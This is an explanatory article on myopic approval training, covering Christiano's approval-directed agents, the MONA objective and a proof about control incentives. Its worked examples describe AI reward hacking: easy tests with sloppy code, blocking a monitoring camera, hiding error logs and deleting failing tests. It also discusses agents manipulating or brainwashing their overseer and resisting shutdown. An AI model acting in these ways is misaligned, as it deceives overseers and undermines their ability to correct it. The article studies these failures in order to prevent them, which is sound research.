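# Myopic approval training and the helpful long-term actions it leaves unrewarded

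## How reinforcement learning credits early actions

Myopic approval training is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries out actions and a numerical reward determines which of them become more likely. Most reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything good that follows it. Myopic approval training gives an action credit only for how promising it seems for the future when the agent takes it. An overseer (the person, group or model whose judgment supplies the training signal) rates the action without waiting to see what happens. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the idea in 2014 under the name "approval-directed agents". *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) turned it into a training objective called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval.

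Myopic approval training is attractive because it gives the agent no reason to use its early actions to set up undeserved reward later. But many early actions that people would want from an agent also bring benefits only later, and these may lose their credit along with the bad ones. The way ordinary reinforcement learning credits early actions helps show why the good and the bad are hard to separate.

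### Return and credit

At each step, an agent observes something about the state of its environment and takes an action, and it may then receive a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is the rule (in current systems, a neural network) that assigns a probability to each available action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to a final one. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward, or a response from the environment that its policy could take into account. By that definition, a language model's thousand-word reply is one step, provided the model receives no reward or response while writing it.

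The quantity that ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes is the return, the sum of rewards from some step $t$ to the end of the episode. In the notation that Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use for it,

$$Z_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t} R(S_k, A_k),$$

where $R(S_k, A_k)$ is the reward for taking action $A_k$ in state $S_k$, and $T$ is the last step. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that arrive later. At $\gamma = 1$ a reward at the end counts as much as one now; at $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. Both the policy and the environment involve chance, so training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return, the average over all the episodes that might happen:

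$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} R(S_t, A_t)\right].$$

Suppose an agent has three steps to repair a faulty program. At the first step it can either reproduce the bug, which fixes nothing and earns 0, or guess at a fix, which looks like progress and earns 0.2. At the second step it edits the code, for no reward. At the third step a set of tests runs, and the agent earns 1 if the program works. If the repair works 80% of the time after the agent reproduces the bug and 30% of the time after it guesses, then the expected return with no discounting is 0.8 for reproducing the bug and 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 for guessing.

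How does a reward at step three reach an action at step one? In policy gradient methods, a standard family of algorithms, the training update has the form

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \sum_{t' \geq t} R(s_{t'}, a_{t'}, s_{t'+1})\right].$$

The term with the logarithm is the direction in which to change the network's parameters $\theta$ so that action $a_t$ becomes more likely. The inner sum is the weight on that change, and it adds up every reward from step $t$ onward. (Rewards from before the action drop out because their average contribution is zero. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, from its online course on reinforcement learning, proves this.) In an episode where the agent reproduces the bug and the tests pass, reproducing the bug gets weight 1, although that action earned nothing when the agent took it. If the tests fail, the weight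 is 0. Over many episodes this averages to 0.8. For guessing, the weights are 1.2 and 0.2, averaging 0.5. Both actions get pushed upward, but they compete for the same probability, so the agent gradually comes to favor reproducing the bug, whose average weight is 0.3 higher.

Discounting shrinks this advantage and, if heavy enough, reverses it. The comparison becomes $0.8\gamma^2$ for reproducing the bug against $0.2 + 0.3\gamma^2$ for guessing, so guessing comes out ahead once $\gamma$ falls below about 0.63. At $\gamma = 0$, reproducing the bug gets no credit.

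Credit here means the part of the training signal that strengthens an action because of its effects. The literature is less settled on the word than the formulas suggest. Pignatelli and colleagues observe that the mathematical nature of credit remains poorly understood, and that the expected return after an action is mostly used as a stand-in. In a small example they give, the first action alone decides whether the agent reaches the rewarded square, yet in a successful episode the update above still gives every later action the same weight of 1. Averaging over many episodes corrects for this statistically, since the later actions all do equally well, but the calculation never records how an action led to the reward.

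### Reward hacks of one step and of several

That indifference does no harm if the reward measures exactly what the designer wants, but rewards usually don't. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the true objective as $r^*$ and the reward used in training as $\tilde{r}$. They call it reward hacking when optimization moves an agent towards behaviour that scores well on $\tilde{r}$ but makes $r^*$ worse. Farquhar and colleagues have a looser definition that is more useful here, under which an agent hacks its reward when it achieves a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. This includes cases where the designer does not understand the behaviour and may never find out.

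They then divide reward hacking into two kinds. In a single-step hack, the policy takes one undesired action and receives a high reward for it. A familiar example is sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they already believe and the users rate the answer highly. In a multi-step hack, the policy achieves a high return by following an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are necessary for that return and neither of which is enough alone.

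One of their test environments allows both multi-step and single-step hacks. A language model writes test cases for a programming problem, then writes code that must pass them. The reward for the test cases depends on whether they are valid and correct, not on whether they cover the problem. The model can therefore write correct but very easy tests, then sloppy code that passes them. This is a multi-step hack because sloppy code would fail good tests, and easy tests gain nothing unless the code takes advantage of them. The model can also use a single-step hack, which needs no preparation, by writing code that checks for each expected test input and returns the expected output.

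The credit for an early action is easy to calculate in a second environment, a toy gridworld adapted from Stuart Armstrong. The agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and get the reward for each. Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward. Its credit comes entirely from the second box, so without discounting, the detour increases the total reward as long as it takes fewer than a hundred extra steps.

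*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up study of that gridworld, describes multi-step strategies as individually innocuous steps that jointly produce an unintended outcome. The original definition is slightly weaker, requiring only that no single step suffice. Such hacks worry people because each step can look fine to an overseer, who would find little wrong with an easy but correct test case. Farquhar and colleagues add that there are far more possible sequences of actions than single actions, and that early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones. They think single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent, though they call this a pragmatic argument. It holds only if each step is small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

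### Informing the overseer and tampering with the evidence

In both environments, the early action changes the basis for a later evaluation. When the evaluator is an overseer who can see only part of what the agent did, an early action can raise a later rating either by helping the overseer see good work more accurately or by making the work look better than it is.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model this situation for training on human feedback. The evaluator does not see the states the agent passed through, only some observations of them. From these the evaluator forms a belief about what happened, and then gives feedback according to the return expected under that belief. Write $G$ for the true return of an episode and $G_{\text{obs}}$ for the return as it appears to the evaluator. The overestimation and underestimation errors are

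$$E^{+} = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^{-} = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}}).$$

They call behaviour that increases either error "misleading" and behaviour that decreases either "informing". An agent can raise $G_{\text{obs}}$ for the same work by reducing underestimation or by increasing overestimation.

The main example is an agent that installs software while a human reads the log. The agent can redirect error messages away from the log. A reader who finds no message about one of the packages may suspect a concealed failure, or may assume that the agent never tried to install it. If the reader is not suspicious enough, hiding errors becomes the policy that training rewards most. In a companion example, the log shows nothing after a successful installation, and an overly sceptical reader assumes that nothing happened. The agent then learns to switch on long, detailed logging that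 the human would rather not have. The detailed log is informative, but not enough to justify its length, like a doctoral student's report on last week's work that fills the whole weekly meeting and leaves no time to discuss what comes next.

Adapting this to single actions gives two working definitions. An *informing action*, such as writing a full record of a test run, makes the overseer's later judgments more accurate. *Tampering*, such as deleting a failing test, raises later ratings without making them more accurate.

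The definitions are usable, but they make the boundary look firmer than it is. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) says an agent tampers with the inputs to a reward function when it changes the relation between those inputs and the relevant facts beyond the intended range of variation. A robot may change what its camera shows by turning its head, but not by taping a picture over the lens. The designer's intention determines the intended range, and the formal model has to take that intention as given. The paper also warns that gathering information can be objectionable, for instance if an agent forcibly interrogates its user to learn what the user wants.

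Withholding information doesn't always indicate bad aims either. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) count one signal as at least as informative as another if one could generate the second from the first by adding noise or discarding detail, without knowing the true state. An action interferes with observations if some other action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but leave the human with a more informative signal. They prove that an assistant which fully shares the human's goals must sometimes interfere, even when the human plays optimally. The assistant may know something the human doesn't, and it can communicate this by choosing what the human sees. For whole policies rather than single actions, they show that there is always an optimal solution without interference. So "informing"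 and "tampering" are best taken to describe how an action affects the overseer's accuracy, not whether the action was good.

### The shared path to later reward

Everitt and colleagues analyse what an agent stands to gain by drawing arrows between the variables that influence one another. Influencing a variable can be a means to reward only if the variable lies on a directed path from one of the agent's actions to a reward. For informing and for tampering the path is the same:

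early action → evidence → overseer's later belief → later rating

A path of this kind shows only that an incentive is possible. Whether one exists depends on the numbers. Suppose the overseer in the program-repair example now rates the finished fix directly, and gives it 0.5 when there is little evidence either way.

| Early action | True worth of the fix | Rating without the action | Rating with it | Change in credit | Overseer's error |
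|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a full test record | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 | falls from 0.3 to 0 |
| Delete a failing test | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 | rises from 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Keep a full test record | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | falls from 0.2 to 0 |

Keeping the record of a good fix and deleting the evidence against a poor one receive the same extra credit. Telling them apart would require the values in the true-worth column, which aren't available in training. The last row shows that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reliably encourage candour either, since an honest record of poor work lowers the agent's reward. Informing the overseer raises the reward when it corrects an underestimate, or when the better-informed overseer then gives guidance that improves the later work.

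Farquhar and colleagues state the general point as a theorem. An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable if it could raise its objective by influencing that variable. When an ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses an action, it has control incentives over every state and reward from that step to the end of the episode. Those later states include the log, the camera and whatever the overseer comes to believe.

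Suppose a training scheme cuts the path, so that no later rating can strengthen an earlier action. Deleting the failing test then no longer gets credit, and neither does keeping the full record. Reproducing the bug raised the later rating only by improving the code, not by changing anyone's beliefs, but it loses its credit too unless the overseer can see at the time that it is worthwhile. Which helpful behaviour loses its credit when the path is cut, and how much of that credit can the overseer's foresight replace?

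## Approval-directed agents

Christiano's original proposal relies on the overseer's foresight for everything. His essay of December 2014, preserved as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, describes a human called Hugh and an artificial agent called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length. He then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

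$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Hugh's rating of } a \text{ after long consideration}\right].$$

Unlike the return in ordinary reinforcement learning, this formula has no sum over later steps. Later consequences affect the rating only through Hugh's expectations, since Christiano advises him to rate an action higher if he expects it to have better consequences. In the program-repair example, Arthur reproduces the bug if Hugh, after a few hours' thought, would rate that above guessing at a fix, so nobody has to wait for the tests to run.

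Christiano contrasts this with goal-directed behaviour, in which an agent chooses actions for their outcomes. His formula is a rule for choosing actions, and the essay leaves open how to build an agent that follows it. MONA later provided one way to train such an agent.

Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical. In the easiest case, Arthur has a system that answers questions in plain English, and he asks it what number between 0 and 1 Hugh would give an action after thinking about it for a few hours. *In defense of maximization*, a later essay by Christiano on Arbital, describes a setup closer to practice. The overseer reviews a small fraction of proposed actions before the agent takes them, and the agent chooses every action to get the most approval if that action were reviewed.

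### The minimum of two abilities

Christiano acknowledges the main drawback. If Arthur plays chess, he should make moves that are actually good, but the rule has him make moves that Hugh would think are good. Arthur makes a decision only if it looks good to both of them, so Christiano concludes that the less able of the two limits the quality of the decisions.

That last clause is a little generous. Suppose Arthur can see that sacrificing his queen wins the game, but Hugh would call it a blunder even after hours of study. Arthur won't play it. He will also play Hugh's favourite move when he can see that it loses, if no amount of thought would change Hugh's mind. His skill at chess matters only so far as it helps him predict Hugh. Christiano says nearly this about an Arthur who can predict Hugh perfectly, who would simply do what Hugh would instruct.

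Hugh would want an Arthur partly to save time, since one Hugh can oversee many agents without rating anything in person. Christiano also thinks the hypothetical Hugh can be much more capable than the real one. He can think about a decision for longer than would ever be worthwhile in practice, with powerful computers and many assistants. He can also judge very small decisions. With a chess program, he might rate each choice about which line of play to explore next, and the final move would follow from those choices. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions a second and Hugh can think hard about each one, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh.

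Christiano's list of resources for Hugh includes the benefit of hindsight, which fits badly with the others. Hindsight would help Hugh rate the queen sacrifice, because he would know that it won. But he would then be judging what happened, whereas the appeal of approval is that it reflects how an action looks beforehand. Raising the limit this way therefore also lets outcomes back into the rating.

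Christiano later grouped approval-directed agents with systems that imitate their users and systems that learn their users' short-term preferences, calling them all "act-based agents". He writes that they share the drawback of having only as much foresight as the user, and that in some sense this is why they are robust. For such agents to behave wisely, the user has to be wise. He thinks it's enough for users to come close to their systems' ability, for example by taking a few days to evaluate a decision that the system makes in seconds. When people can't understand how an action would help them, the agent doesn't take it.

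### What the limit buys

The advantages Christiano claims mostly come from Hugh's continuing involvement. A goal-directed agent may never correct a wrong goal or a mistake in a less obvious design choice, such as how it reasons about very small probabilities or infinite quantities. An approval-directed agent has to commit to very little in advance. When something unforeseen happens, it does whatever Hugh would most approve of, which can include fixing its own reasoning or replacing its overseer.

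This covers switching the agent off. An agent pursuing a goal may have reason to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, written about a year after the original essay, Christiano considers an agent that has strong instructions to shut down but believes it could serve its users better by continuing. If the user would rate shutting down more highly than continuing, the agent shuts down. He admits that this does little to explain how a reasoner should doubt itself, since the human overseer does the doubting.

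Christiano also expects mistakes to be mild. If Hugh is apathetic and only glances at actions before rating them, Christiano predicts in the 2014 essay that the agent will behave lackadaisically. Hugh would soon notice, unless he had approved of actions that hid the problem. If Arthur turns out smarter than expected, the only harm is that some of his intelligence goes unused. By contrast, a capable agent with the wrong goal has reasons to conceal the error.

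The prediction about apathetic Hugh is less certain than the one about shutting down. Hugh cares about good consequences, and Christiano says that his approval is a stand-in for them. Arthur takes the action with the highest rating, and when there are many candidates, that will often be one that Hugh overrates. A careless Hugh probably does get careless work if Arthur chooses among a few ordinary options, but if Arthur searches very widely, he may find an action that looks excellent at a glance and is harmful. Ryan Carey made a similar objection in a comment on the essay about act-based agents. He accepted that errors might be harmless for actions like those that humans take, but thought that an optimizing agent could still reach extreme actions nobody had foreseen.

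Christiano also hopes to improve the overseer and the agent together. An overseer who judged outcomes directly would need to be able, at least in principle, to evaluate the whole future. Judging an action requires much less. Christiano argues that the overseer needs to know everything the agent knows but no more, and illustrates this with a diamond hidden in one of two boxes. People could therefore start with simple agents and ordinary human overseers, then use each generation of agents to help oversee the next.

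### Why ratings need magnitudes

Christiano uses an example about a bridge to show what goes wrong if Hugh takes the obvious approach of rating the best action 1 and everything else 0. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across, and he thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse. He also believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If the bridge is sound, Hugh will rate crossing 1 and waiting 0, and if it isn't, he will do the reverse. Arthur's expected rating is therefore 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for waiting, so he drives across.

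That decision is right 99 times in 100. But the method treats a needless wait and a fatal fall as equally bad mistakes, and no sensible driver would. Christiano offers two remedies. Hugh can rate actions by whether they were best given what Arthur knew, so that crossing earns a high rating only if Arthur knew it was safe. Or Hugh can rate the results, giving a very bad rating for driving onto a bridge that collapses and only a small penalty for excess caution. The ratings below are illustrative.

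| How Hugh rates | Cross, bridge sound | Cross, bridge collapses | Wait, bridge sound | Wait, bridge unsound | Expected: cross | Expected: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action gets 1, others 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Best action given Arthur's knowledge gets 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ratings reflect how good the result is | 1 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

Christiano thinks Hugh should probably both rate actions by what Arthur knew and grade their results. Rating by Arthur's knowledge works only if Hugh can tell what Arthur knew. Grading the results requires Hugh to judge how much better or worse one result is than another, and a small error can change what Arthur does. If Hugh rates waiting at 0.98 instead of 0.995, Arthur drives across again. When one end of the scale has to represent a disaster, ordinary actions get ratings close together at the other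 end, so small errors matter more.

The problem in this example arises because the overseer knows more than the agent. Arthur acts on a guess about what Hugh knows when it would be better to ask him. Christiano wants Hugh to approve of being consulted, and in high-stakes settings he wants Arthur to check with the real Hugh occasionally, even when Arthur has already predicted him correctly. These checks protect against cases where Arthur is confident but wrong.

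### Learning approval from examples

In a harder version of the proposal, Arthur starts without a description of Hugh that he can understand, so he has to learn what approval is from labelled examples. He keeps a probabilistic model of his observations and of the approval value, $\text{approval}_T(a)$, for each time $T$ and action $a$. At each step he takes the action with the highest expected approval and records what he observes next. Hugh may enter an approval value for any time and action, including actions that Arthur never took.

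If Arthur is clever enough, he will eventually work out that approval means whatever Hugh later types in. Christiano compares him with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximizes its total future reward. AIXI would try to control whoever enters the reward, but Christiano writes that Arthur will "make no effort to manipulate these judgments".

In a later exchange with readers, Christiano explained this with an example. Suppose action X would make Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. Without manipulation, he would rate X 0.5 and Y 0.6. An agent that cares about the rating it actually receives gets 0.7 by taking X and 0.6 by taking Y, so it takes X. Arthur compares the two actions under the same assumption about whether Hugh's ratings have gone up. Y is rated higher if they have (0.8 to 0.7) and if they haven't (0.6 to 0.5), so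 Arthur takes Y.

The protection depends on Hugh rating actions that Arthur didn't take. If Hugh rated only the chosen action, after it had affected him, X would look better even to an agent with no interest in later steps. Looking only one step ahead therefore removes the motive for slow manipulation but doesn't rule out manipulation that works immediately.

The argument also doesn't cover an action that reverses Hugh's ranking. Suppose Arthur can hack Hugh's judgment or do nothing. The normal Hugh rates doing nothing as 1 and hacking as 0, and the hacked Hugh does the opposite. If Arthur thinks there is a probability $p$ that he will hack Hugh, then the expected rating of hacking is $p$ and that of doing nothing is $1-p$. If $p$ is above one half, hacking has the higher expected rating, so Arthur hacks Hugh and makes his own prediction true. Christiano accepted that this could happen. He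 said the stronger protections were to keep single actions too small to contain an attack, and to define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action did not happen. The claim of "no effort to manipulate" is therefore too strong for the version learned from examples. Christiano already said in the 2014 essay that he would not want to use that version in a high-stakes situation.

### Approval inside the agent

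Arthur has to predict Hugh's ratings, and he might do this in a goal-directed way, choosing calculations because they will improve his predictions, which would give him a goal after all. Christiano proposes applying approval-direction internally too, so that Arthur carries out a calculation because Hugh would rate the decision to do so highly. The regress stops at ordinary program instructions and simple heuristics, which run without any reasoning about approval, as they do inside a goal-directed system.

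Christiano thinks internal approval-direction could work better than maximizing Hugh's ratings. Hugh will sometimes rate an action highly because he misunderstands it, and an agent looking for high ratings might seek out such mistakes. If Hugh also judges how Arthur looks for actions, he would disapprove of a search for his errors. This depends on Hugh recognizing such a search from its individual steps. One reader complained that the idea merely moves Hugh's errors down a level. Christiano said his largest worry about the scheme was whether approved small decisions would add up to approved overall behaviour.

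Another reader illustrated the danger by supposing that Arthur could run a perfect simulation of Hugh, show a separate copy of it each possible action, and let the copy register its approval on a dial. The reader argued that a wide enough search would find a sequence of actions whose description brainwashes the simulated Hugh into turning the dial all the way up. Christiano replied that this happens only if Arthur searches over sequences and Hugh rates each sequence as a whole, whereas a search over single actions looks only for one that Hugh would approve of. He added that the harm comes from describing the sequence to Hugh, not from carrying it out.

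The reply reduces the opportunity for manipulation, but how much depends on what counts as one action. One move of a robot's arm leaves little room to brainwash anyone, while a language model's whole answer has room for a persuasive and misleading argument. In a follow-up essay, Christiano grants that an agent could optimize an action so that merely looking at it distorts the overseer's judgment, and he reports that some safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker. His main defence is an overseer smarter than whatever process generates the actions, so safety also depends on the overseer's ability.

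### Whether the agent wants a wiser overseer

Christiano says Arthur would try to improve Hugh's ability, which would help a great deal if so much depends on it. Goal-directed agents want to know more, and approval-directed agents "also want their overseers to be wiser and know more".

Under the rule for choosing actions, this holds only when Hugh would already approve of becoming wiser. Suppose Hugh reviews Arthur's code but can't spot a certain kind of security flaw. Arthur can either write the next feature, which Hugh would rate at 0.6, or prepare a short lesson about the flaw. If Hugh knows he is weak on security, he might rate the lesson at 0.8, and Arthur prepares it. If Hugh thinks he knows enough, he might rate it at 0.3, and Arthur writes the feature. Arthur's choice doesn't depend on how much the lesson would improve Hugh's later ratings.

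Hugh's long consideration helps somewhat. Given a day to think, he may realize that he has never checked for this kind of flaw. But he can't discover by thinking alone that a particular piece of code leaks passwords if he doesn't have the relevant facts. Some of the overseers who would gain most from a lesson don't suspect that they need one.

In an easily missed qualification, Christiano says that approval-directed systems inherit their stability or instability from their overseers. His plan to scale up overseers and agents together requires early overseers to approve of more powerful successors and to recognize which changes are improvements. One reader saw a danger in the second requirement, since a proposed new overseer might be a manipulator who has talked Hugh into handing over control.

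Still, Arthur has one advantage over an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. That agent can earn as much extra credit for deleting a failing test as for keeping a test record, because both can raise a later rating. Arthur gets nothing from a higher later rating. He keeps the record if Hugh approves of keeping records, and leaves the failing test alone if Hugh disapproves of deleting tests. Hugh can tell informing from tampering whenever he understands the action beforehand, and most people would understand these two.

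### The concerns that remained

Becoming wiser might also change Hugh's values. Christiano writes that the overseer's values stay stable as the overseer changes, but later in the same essay he worries that thinking for a very long time might alter Hugh's priorities. Hugh might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that he lives in a simulation. Christiano's remedy is to limit the reflection to something like a few hours at a desk under normal conditions. This limit is sensible, but it gives up part of his answer to the ability problem, which relied on a Hugh who could think for much longer than any real person would. His follow-up limits reflection further for agents that learn from real ratings, because the overseer must actually do the thinking, perhaps over a week with the help of existing AI systems. Christiano leaves open whether that would inform an overseer well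 enough.

In 2014, Christiano named three questions as priorities for further research. The first two were whether approval-directed agents could be as useful as goal-directed ones without an extremely powerful overseer, and whether people could define approval by examples. He was cautiously optimistic about both. The third, which he thought was the most important, was whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent agent of this kind without goal-directed behaviour arising inside it. He guessed that this would depend on how AI developed.

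Later writers have kept the idea and these doubts about it. Abram Demski, in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), presents approval of individual actions as a way to avoid building agents that manipulate the humans whose judgment they maximize. He asks how anyone could trust a learned model of human approval, and how such agents could compete with systems that plan ahead. Steven Byrnes takes up both problems in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026). (IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is the method Christiano later developed for building such agents.) Byrnes argues that the protection against manipulation comes from having the present Hugh judge each plan, since he has not been brainwashed and dislikes a plan to brainwash him.

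Byrnes thinks something like this already happens in people. Someone who admires an honest friend may refuse to trick that friend into thinking him honest, even if he is sure the trick would work, because the friend as he imagines him now would be appalled. This is some evidence that imagined approval can keep a capable mind from deceiving the person whose approval it wants. But imagined approval doesn't help the friend judge plans he can't understand. A powerful agent might need billions or trillions of evaluations, more than real people could provide, so a learned imitation of the overseer would have to make them. If the agent proposed an experiment in a branch of physics that the overseer had never heard of, a faithful imitation wouldn't know how to judge it either, and Byrnes offers no solution to this problem.

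## The MONA training objective and the incentives it removes

Christiano's Arthur predicts what Hugh would think of each action and acts on the prediction. An agent trained with MONA doesn't have to make such predictions, because the overseer rates its actions during training, and each rating makes the action more or less likely, as rewards do in any reinforcement learning (RL). In ordinary RL, rewards from later steps also change how likely earlier actions become. MONA removes this effect, so the overseer has to forecast an action's later consequences and include them in the rating.

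### From the full return to a single step

Under ordinary RL, the policy in state $s_i$ should pick

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\left( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[v(s_{i+1})\right] \right),$$

where $v(s_{i+1})$ is the value of the next state, the sum of rewards that the agent can expect from there to the end of the episode. Farquhar and colleagues begin by deleting the second term. That leaves a greedy policy, which takes whatever action pays most now:

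$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\; r(s_i, a).$$

This is the $\gamma = 0$ case described earlier, in which the agent guesses at a fix because reproducing the bug gets no credit.

To get long-term behaviour back, they split the reward in two. The instantaneous reward $r^I$ is what the environment pays at that step. The approval reward $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the episode. The MONA objective maximizes their sum, one step at a time:

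$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\left( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \right).$$

Suppose the overseer expects the repair to work 80% of the time after the agent reproduces the bug and 30% of the time after a guess, and sets the approval to match. Reproducing the bug then scores 0 + 0.8 and guessing scores 0.2 + 0.3. These are the expected returns that ordinary RL had to learn from many episodes. If the overseer instead expects only a 45% success rate after the agent reproduces the bug, the scores are 0.45 and 0.5, and the agent learns to guess. It keeps guessing however well reproducing the bug would have worked, because no test result can change either score. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA does find an optimal policy if the approval equals the true value of what follows under an optimal policy.

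For neural networks, MONA cuts each recorded episode into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward, and runs the usual policy gradient update. This reduces the inner sum over later rewards, in the update formula given earlier, to a single term. Training still covers every step, in whatever states the agent's earlier actions led to, so a model that writes tests and then code still practices passing its own tests. But the tests get no credit when the code succeeds. That success can affect how the model writes tests only through spillover, because the same network writes both.

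A myopically trained agent can still act on a long plan. Language models learn by predicting one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. A MONA agent's first action can prepare for its fifth if the overseer approved of the preparation at the time, or if the model already had the habit before MONA training began.

### What approval may draw on

Mathematically, approval is just more reward, and an overseer could calculate it in any way. Farquhar and colleagues add the restriction that approval should not depend on observing what the action led to.

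Within that limit, the overseer can put a lot of work into a forecast. A developer might write a scoring rule by hand, train a reward model on human preferences, ask another language model, or commission a research project to judge an action. The agent may also explain beforehand why its action is a good idea, although this gives it more opportunity to win a high rating through persuasion within the step. The limit does exclude a popular automatic method for rating steps in mathematical reasoning, which completes the solution many times from a given step and scores the step by how often the final answer is correct.

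A score based on what happens after an action looks like approval, but it still rewards the action for its later results. When Farquhar and colleagues rated loan summaries by the decisions a frozen model went on to make, reward hacking returned.

The rule is less clear about an action's immediate result. Commenting on a blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, one contributor discusses an agent that books restaurant tables. The contributor recommends letting the overseer see the page that each click opens, which would help the overseer avoid approving a click on the wrong link. The page shows the result of only that one step. A designer who allows this has to decide where a step ends, and a longer step shows the overseer more of the outcome.

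### Foresight from optimization and foresight from reward

In the same post, Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two ways training can make an agent look ahead. "Foresight-via-optimization" comes from the value term that MONA deletes. Later reward strengthens earlier actions, so training can find good early actions that nobody understands. They think most of the power of reinforcement learning normally comes from this kind of foresight. "Foresight-via-reward" comes from an overseer who gives more reward to actions that seem useful for the future. People already design rewards this way informally, partly so that the algorithm doesn't have to work out which early action mattered. In MONA's basic form, all the foresight it trains into an agent comes from the overseer's reward.

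Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight at night. Work on scalable oversight, which helps people judge tasks they can't judge unaided, aims to widen the beam. MONA is meant to remove the agent's incentive to leave it. They don't think this limits an agent to what a person would have done, because it could work at a speed and scale that no person could match, or think of a new strategy and explain why it would succeed.

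The MONA paper argues that even if an agent knew of a strategy its overseer wouldn't understand, the agent would have no reason to learn to use it, because the strategy would bring no extra approval or immediate reward and would probably have drawbacks.

This works well if an overseer who foresees a good result also sees how it will come about. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, discussed cases where that fails. Filan imagines an AI that proposes a new corporate structure. An overseer who can't see where it leads gives it no special approval. An overseer who sees that it will make money through something disreputable disapproves. But an overseer who correctly predicts the profits and misses how the company will make them approves the setup for a multi-step hack, which myopic training then reinforces.

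Lindner agreed that this would defeat the method but found it hard to think of realistic cases, apart from overseers who rely on something like a prediction market. Filan replied that an overseer might well know what a company or a computer program is meant to maximize without being able to trace how it will do so. The overseer therefore needs to understand how an outcome will come about, which takes more than forecasting it well.

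### Theorem 3.1 and its proof

The formal case for MONA is a short theorem about causal influence diagrams, the arrow drawings described earlier. In each diagram, one variable is the decision, here the action $a_i$, and others are utilities, the quantities that training maximizes by adjusting that decision. The utilities in ordinary RL are all the rewards from step $i$ to the last step $T$, while in MONA they are only $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$.

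Farquhar and colleagues show that when a MONA agent chooses $a_i$, it has control incentives over $s_i$, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, but not over the later states $s_{i+1}, \ldots, s_T$ or the later rewards. The ordinary agent has control incentives over all of them.

The proof uses a criterion from earlier work by Tom Everitt and others. A diagram with a single decision allows a control incentive over a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to a utility. Under ordinary RL there is such a path to the reward at any later step $j$:

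$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j.$$

Every state on the path therefore qualifies, and so does the reward at its end. Under MONA the action still affects later states and rewards, so these arrows remain. But $r_j$ is no longer a utility for this decision, and neither is anything downstream of it. Only two paths end in a utility:

$$a_i \to s_i \to r^I_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad a_i \to s_i \to r^A_i.$$

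The training objective and the proof seem to use $s_i$ differently. In the objective, $s_i$ is the state in which the agent chooses $a_i$, so $a_i$ can't affect it. In the proof, $s_i$ comes after $a_i$ and before the rewards, so it makes more sense to read it as the action's immediate result. A MONA agent therefore still gains from making that result look good. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to make a human rater think an action will lead to desirable outcomes.

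The negative half of the theorem is stronger because the absence of any path rules out an incentive whatever the diagram's numerical values, while a path shows only that an incentive is possible. This result still depends on having the right diagram. There is no arrow from a later state to $r^A_i$ only because the overseer is not allowed to look at later consequences. If the overseer checks how step five went before rating step one, the arrow returns, along with the incentive to influence the steps in between.

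### The same theorem for helpful actions

The definition of a control incentive does not distinguish good influences from bad ones. The theorem therefore applies to the complete test record as well as the deleted test, and a helpful action can still earn credit only through $r^A_i$.

An agent that already keeps a test record can lose the habit under MONA. The argument that MONA agents won't learn opaque strategies, because these have drawbacks and bring no extra reward, applies to helpful actions too. Suppose that writing the record lowers the immediate reward by 0.02 because it makes the output longer, and that the record would later raise the overseer's rating of a good fix by 0.3. Keeping the record then has a net advantage of 0.28 under ordinary RL but a disadvantage of 0.02 under MONA, so MONA training gradually removes the habit unless the overseer adds more than 0.02 of approval for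 it.

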